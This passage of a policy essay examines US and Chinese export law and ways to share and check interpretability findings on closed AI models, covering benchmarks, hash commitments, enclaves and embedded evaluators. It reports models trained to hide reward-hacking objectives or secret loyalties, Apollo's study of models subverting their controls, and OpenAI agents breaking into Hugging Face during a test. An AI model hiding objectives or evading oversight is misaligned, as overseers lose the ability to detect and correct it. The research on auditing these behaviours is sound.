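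Section 734.8 treats technology as intended for publication "to the extent that" the researchers are free to publish it, which suggests a more lenient reading that judges each result separately. The methods would then stay exempt, and only the withheld findings would lose the exemption. This seems the better reading, but a laboratory would want BIS to confirm it before relying on it.

The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reviews a paper before publication only to make sure it does not accidentally reveal proprietary information that the sponsor supplied, such as a model's width. The rules have no provision for a private review that looks for dangerous findings. Researchers may, however, voluntarily submit their work to the American government, and the work still counts as intended for publication if they release it in line with the outcome of the government's review. A government office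 that screened interpretability papers would therefore fit existing law better than a company committee would.

Section 734.10 also exempts unpublished technology that someone releases to develop or apply a technical standard, provided that the standard is public or its drafters intend to publish it. The technology must be EAR99 or subject only to the mildest controls, as most interpretability methods probably are. American and Chinese engineers could then discuss an unpublished way of testing probes while drafting a common standard for such tests. An engineer from a company on the Entity List could also take part, because the exemption takes the technology outside the EAR.

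### China's catalogue

Chinese participants would also have to follow China's rules. BIS's regulations state that complying with them does not release anyone from foreign law. China's commerce and science ministries maintain a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. Chinese law counts transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation as exports, so a joint research project could qualify.

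In August 2020, China added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. One entry covers recommending content to users based on data analysis. Another covers "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology", including speech recognition and understanding what a user wants. The United States was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, and the change gave Beijing a say in whether TikTok's recommendation algorithm could go to an American buyer.

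These entries describe what a technology does for its users and don't mention weights, activations or methods for studying them. A Chinese official could still argue that a detailed account of how a company's chatbot infers what its users want is a restricted technology, and could make the same argument about a method for improving that ability. The ministries would decide whether the restriction applies. They can also amend the catalogue, as they did in July 2025 to add processes for making battery materials, so a Chinese laboratory would have to check the current version before each exchange.

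The catalogue has not stopped Alibaba from releasing Qwen's weights and the *Qwen-Scope* autoencoders. Beijing has tolerated such releases for open-weight models, but it might treat a closed model such as Qwen3-Max differently.

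## Testing methods and sharing results without exposing a model

American law lets companies publish almost anything they learn about their own models, so what foreign scientists can check depends mainly on what companies choose to share. If a company shares a method but withholds the results from its closed model, these scientists can't tell whether the method works on the models that matter most. They have to trust the company or try the method on weaker models. Trusting the company is a poor substitute for checking the results, because promising interpretability methods have failed at practical tasks.

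Sparse autoencoders are the best-known case. In March 2025, seven months after Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues there published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) unlike those in the training set. An ordinary probe on the model's activations was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts. Classifiers using more features could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat text closed only about half the gap. The team decided to make sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

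Anyone could check this result because the experiments used Gemma 2, an open-weight model. If Google had run them on Gemini and withheld the result, a laboratory in Shanghai might have built a safety monitor on autoencoder features without knowing that a simpler tool worked better.

### Benchmarks on open models

Benchmarks let scientists compare methods without access to anyone's closed model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses GPT-2 small and models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the largest with eight billion weights. Half of it tests methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model that do a particular task. It scores a circuit C by

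f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one, and m(N) is the result for the whole model N. To get m(C), the researchers leave the circuit C alone and replace the activations on all connections outside it with activations from a different prompt. To get m(∅), they replace the activations on every connection. If m(N) = 5, m(C) = 4 and m(∅) = 1, the circuit accounts for (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 75% of the model's performance.

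A method could raise f just by naming a bigger circuit, so the benchmark calculates f at many sizes and takes the area under the curve:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk,

where C_k contains a fraction k of the model's connections. A method scores well if it finds the important connections first.

The other half of MIB tests whether a method can find a single intermediate quantity, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers move that quantity from one prompt's activations to another's and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. A method that learned the relevant directions from examples did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw coordinates.

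SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders on eight measures, from how well they reconstruct activations to how well they help a model unlearn a subject. It includes more than 200 trained autoencoders of eight types, all publicly released. Good reconstruction did not reliably predict usefulness. Matryoshka autoencoders, which have to reconstruct activations from a small set of features as well as from the full set, did slightly worse on older measures, including reconstruction, but were much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder.

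Scores on open models may not carry over to closed ones, as Google found when it moved its attention probe from Gemma to Gemini. A company could run a benchmark on its closed model and publish only the scores, but readers would have to trust them. Benchmarks on ordinary models are also limited because nobody knows the complete right answer. A high CPR shows that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that researchers have understood it.

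### Models with a planted property

Researchers can test a method against a known answer by training a model to have a hidden property and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

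Four teams had three days to find the model's undisclosed objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

This is good evidence that inside access helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability does, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the other teams made progress partly by searching that data. Anthropic researchers and their collaborators later planted the same kind of objective in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released the result, so scientists anywhere can now repeat the exercise.

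AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this on a larger scale. The researchers planted 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They used two kinds of training data and two ways of training the model not to confess, and made one model for each combination of behaviour, data and method, 56 in total. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals, especially ones that had another model write varied prompts. Interpretability tools sometimes helped. Some tools that found good evidence on their own did not make the agent more successful, because it also had to choose when to use them and interpret what they returned.

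A method that finds planted properties may not find ones that arose by accident. AuditBench's results depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted, and models trained on documents about the behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on examples of it. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that researchers can read from a model's activations even on unrelated text. A deceptive habit that develops slowly over a long training run may leave no such traces. Because all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the benchmark also provides little evidence of how often a method would wrongly flag a model without one.

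Models with planted behaviours would still suit rival states well, because finding the behaviour can be hard even when the model contains nothing secret. A Chinese laboratory could plant a behaviour in a Qwen model, send it to an American team, and reveal the behaviour after the team had tried to find it. The Americans could do the same with Llama. Each side would learn how good the other's methods were without having to trust a score it couldn't check.

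### Sharing part of a finding

A foreign government cannot learn from any of this what a company has found in its closed model unless the company releases something about the model or lets somebody examine it. The table compares six arrangements, with "rival" meaning a laboratory or government in the other country.

| Arrangement | What the rival learns | What it can check | What may leak |
|---|---|---|---|
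| Announce that a mechanism exists | Which question to ask | Nothing about the closed model | Very little |
| Demonstrate it on an open model | A method and a working example | Everything about the open model | Clues about where to look in others |
| Delay disclosure | The full finding, later | The finding, if it can examine the model by then | Clues about the next model |
| Tell a trusted group | Nothing, unless it belongs | Nothing, unless it belongs | Whatever a member passes on |
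| Run outsiders' code on the closed model | The results of its own tests | Whether a method works on that model | Anything the code can put in its output |
| Admit an independent evaluator | A published judgement | The evaluator's procedure, but little of the evidence | What the evaluator's staff remember |

A company that announces a mechanism but withholds the details can let readers check later that it hasn't changed its claim. It writes the finding in a document and publishes a hash of that document with the announcement. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a document but nobody can turn back into the document. When the company releases the finding years later, readers can confirm that the text matches the hash. The document must include a long random string. Otherwise, if the secret were only which of 32 layers carries a concept, a rival could hash all 32 possible statements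 and see which one matched. The method proves that the company made the claim at the time, but the claim could still be false.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the maker of a product 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI developer could also delay publication, but a flaw inside a model may last until the company trains a replacement, so the developer could promise to publish when it retires the model. The finding would then give a rival less of an advantage, though it might still largely apply to the model's successor.

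In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended sharing risky work within a trusted group. This already happens informally. Anthropic, for example, sent Neel Nanda a draft of its J-space paper. Companies have a more formal arrangement for security. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. All of those members were American companies.

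### Running code on a model that nobody can copy

The fifth arrangement in the table lets outsiders test a method on a model without receiving its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University runs with US government funding, does this for open-weight models that are too large for most universities to run. A researcher uses the *nnsight* library to write a short program that might, for example, record the activations at one layer or add a direction to them. The program runs on a server that already has the model loaded, and the server returns only the values the researcher asked for. The service has offered models as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

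A host that serves open-weight models has little to protect, since anyone can download them. If the same interface served a closed model, users could retrieve raw activations and later compute any direction from them, so the host would have to limit the output.

If the host allows only one number per test, an accuracy in whole percentage points, there are 101 possible values, so each test returns at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. A direction with 5,000 coordinates of 16 bits each contains 80,000 bits, so extracting it in full would take about 12,000 tests. But identifying one of 64 layers takes only log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so a program written to leak information could return the layer number in place of an accuracy in a single test. Three tests could reveal the model's width. Limiting the output therefore protects artefacts such as the direction well, but it does little to protect locations such as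 the layer number unless the host also reads the code before running it.

The foreign scientist has the opposite worry, that the host will run a different program and invent the result. A secure enclave is meant to prevent this. This part of a chip keeps its memory encrypted, even from the machine's owner, and signs a statement identifying the exact program it ran. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried the idea with Anthropic and AISI. The setup let AISI keep its test questions secret from the developer and let the developer keep its model weights secret from AISI. The pilot used GPT-2 instead of a commercial model, so it showed that the procedure works but not that it is practical at full size.

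The enclave's signature can prove that the test ran on a particular file of weights, but even a perfect enclave cannot prove that customers are using the same file.

### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies have offered the most access to independent evaluators. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that Hobbhahn heads, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

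Few details existed at that point. Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. It acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work.

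The negotiations that followed were largely about findings. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October because they feared that staff would carry secrets to competitors. Suggestions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports. A person who had dealt with the companies said that what they regard as vital intellectual property can be the same information that an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

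Anthropic reached an agreement with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, by 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without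 revealing what was removed.

By default, Anthropic does not share a model's architecture even with the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that evaluators may also work for other companies, and adds that Anthropic will generally try to share the architecture when there is a strong enough case. METR's team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Architecture hardly matters for most safety questions, but training a new probe or autoencoder requires knowing the width of the layers, so an independent check of an interpretability finding would need either an exception or a tool that hides the dimensions.

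UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has reached the highest. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without consent.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and its terms are tighter:

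- Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out.
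- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests. It states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training.

Goodfire's assessment is the only one of the four built around interpretability, and it is the least like an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had earlier discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's managers thought the firm could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. A contractor of that kind has to separate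 methods from findings as part of its business. It takes its tools from one client to the next but has to leave behind what they revealed, although its staff will remember some of it.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI can keep much of a finding from the public. OpenAI may ask Transluce to cut intellectual property and other non-public information from its report, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know where the gaps are. Apollo has a similar right to explain how cuts affect its conclusions. It can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds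 Good Evaluators*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog.

Critics think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. This report comes from one small news site, but it is consistent with the conditions Apollo had already described.

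More access would not solve every problem. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

### Across the US–China divide

Cooperation that uses open models already spans China and the United States. MIB tests methods on both Chinese and American models, and anyone can download the models in AuditBench. In 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's open-weight models, which required no agreement with China. Chinese scientists can't examine Claude or GPT in the same way, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its service in China.

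For closed models, none of these arrangements seems to include both the United States and China. Every company that signed the White House accord on independent evaluation is American, and none of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named is Chinese. China was not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Placing a Chinese evaluator inside an American company would raise the legal problem of deemed exports, in addition to the company's fear of leaks. The Chinese government could read METR's reports, but it would be relying on an American organisation that the American company had chosen.

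In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its nuclear test site and measure the force of an explosion without seeing how the bomb worked. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. The Open Skies Treaty has a similar protection, which lets the country under observation inspect the visitors' aircraft before the flight or insist that they use one of its own.

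An American company could likewise let Chinese scientists choose a test, inspect the code, run it on the company's computers and release a single score. If the test ran in an enclave, the scientists would have to rely on the chip's signature to believe the score, and the chip would probably come from Nvidia, an American firm subject to American law. The US government would have the same doubts about a Chinese closed model running on Huawei's chips. Until both governments trust the same hardware, or let visitors bring their own, tests on a closed model will mainly convince people who already trust its host.
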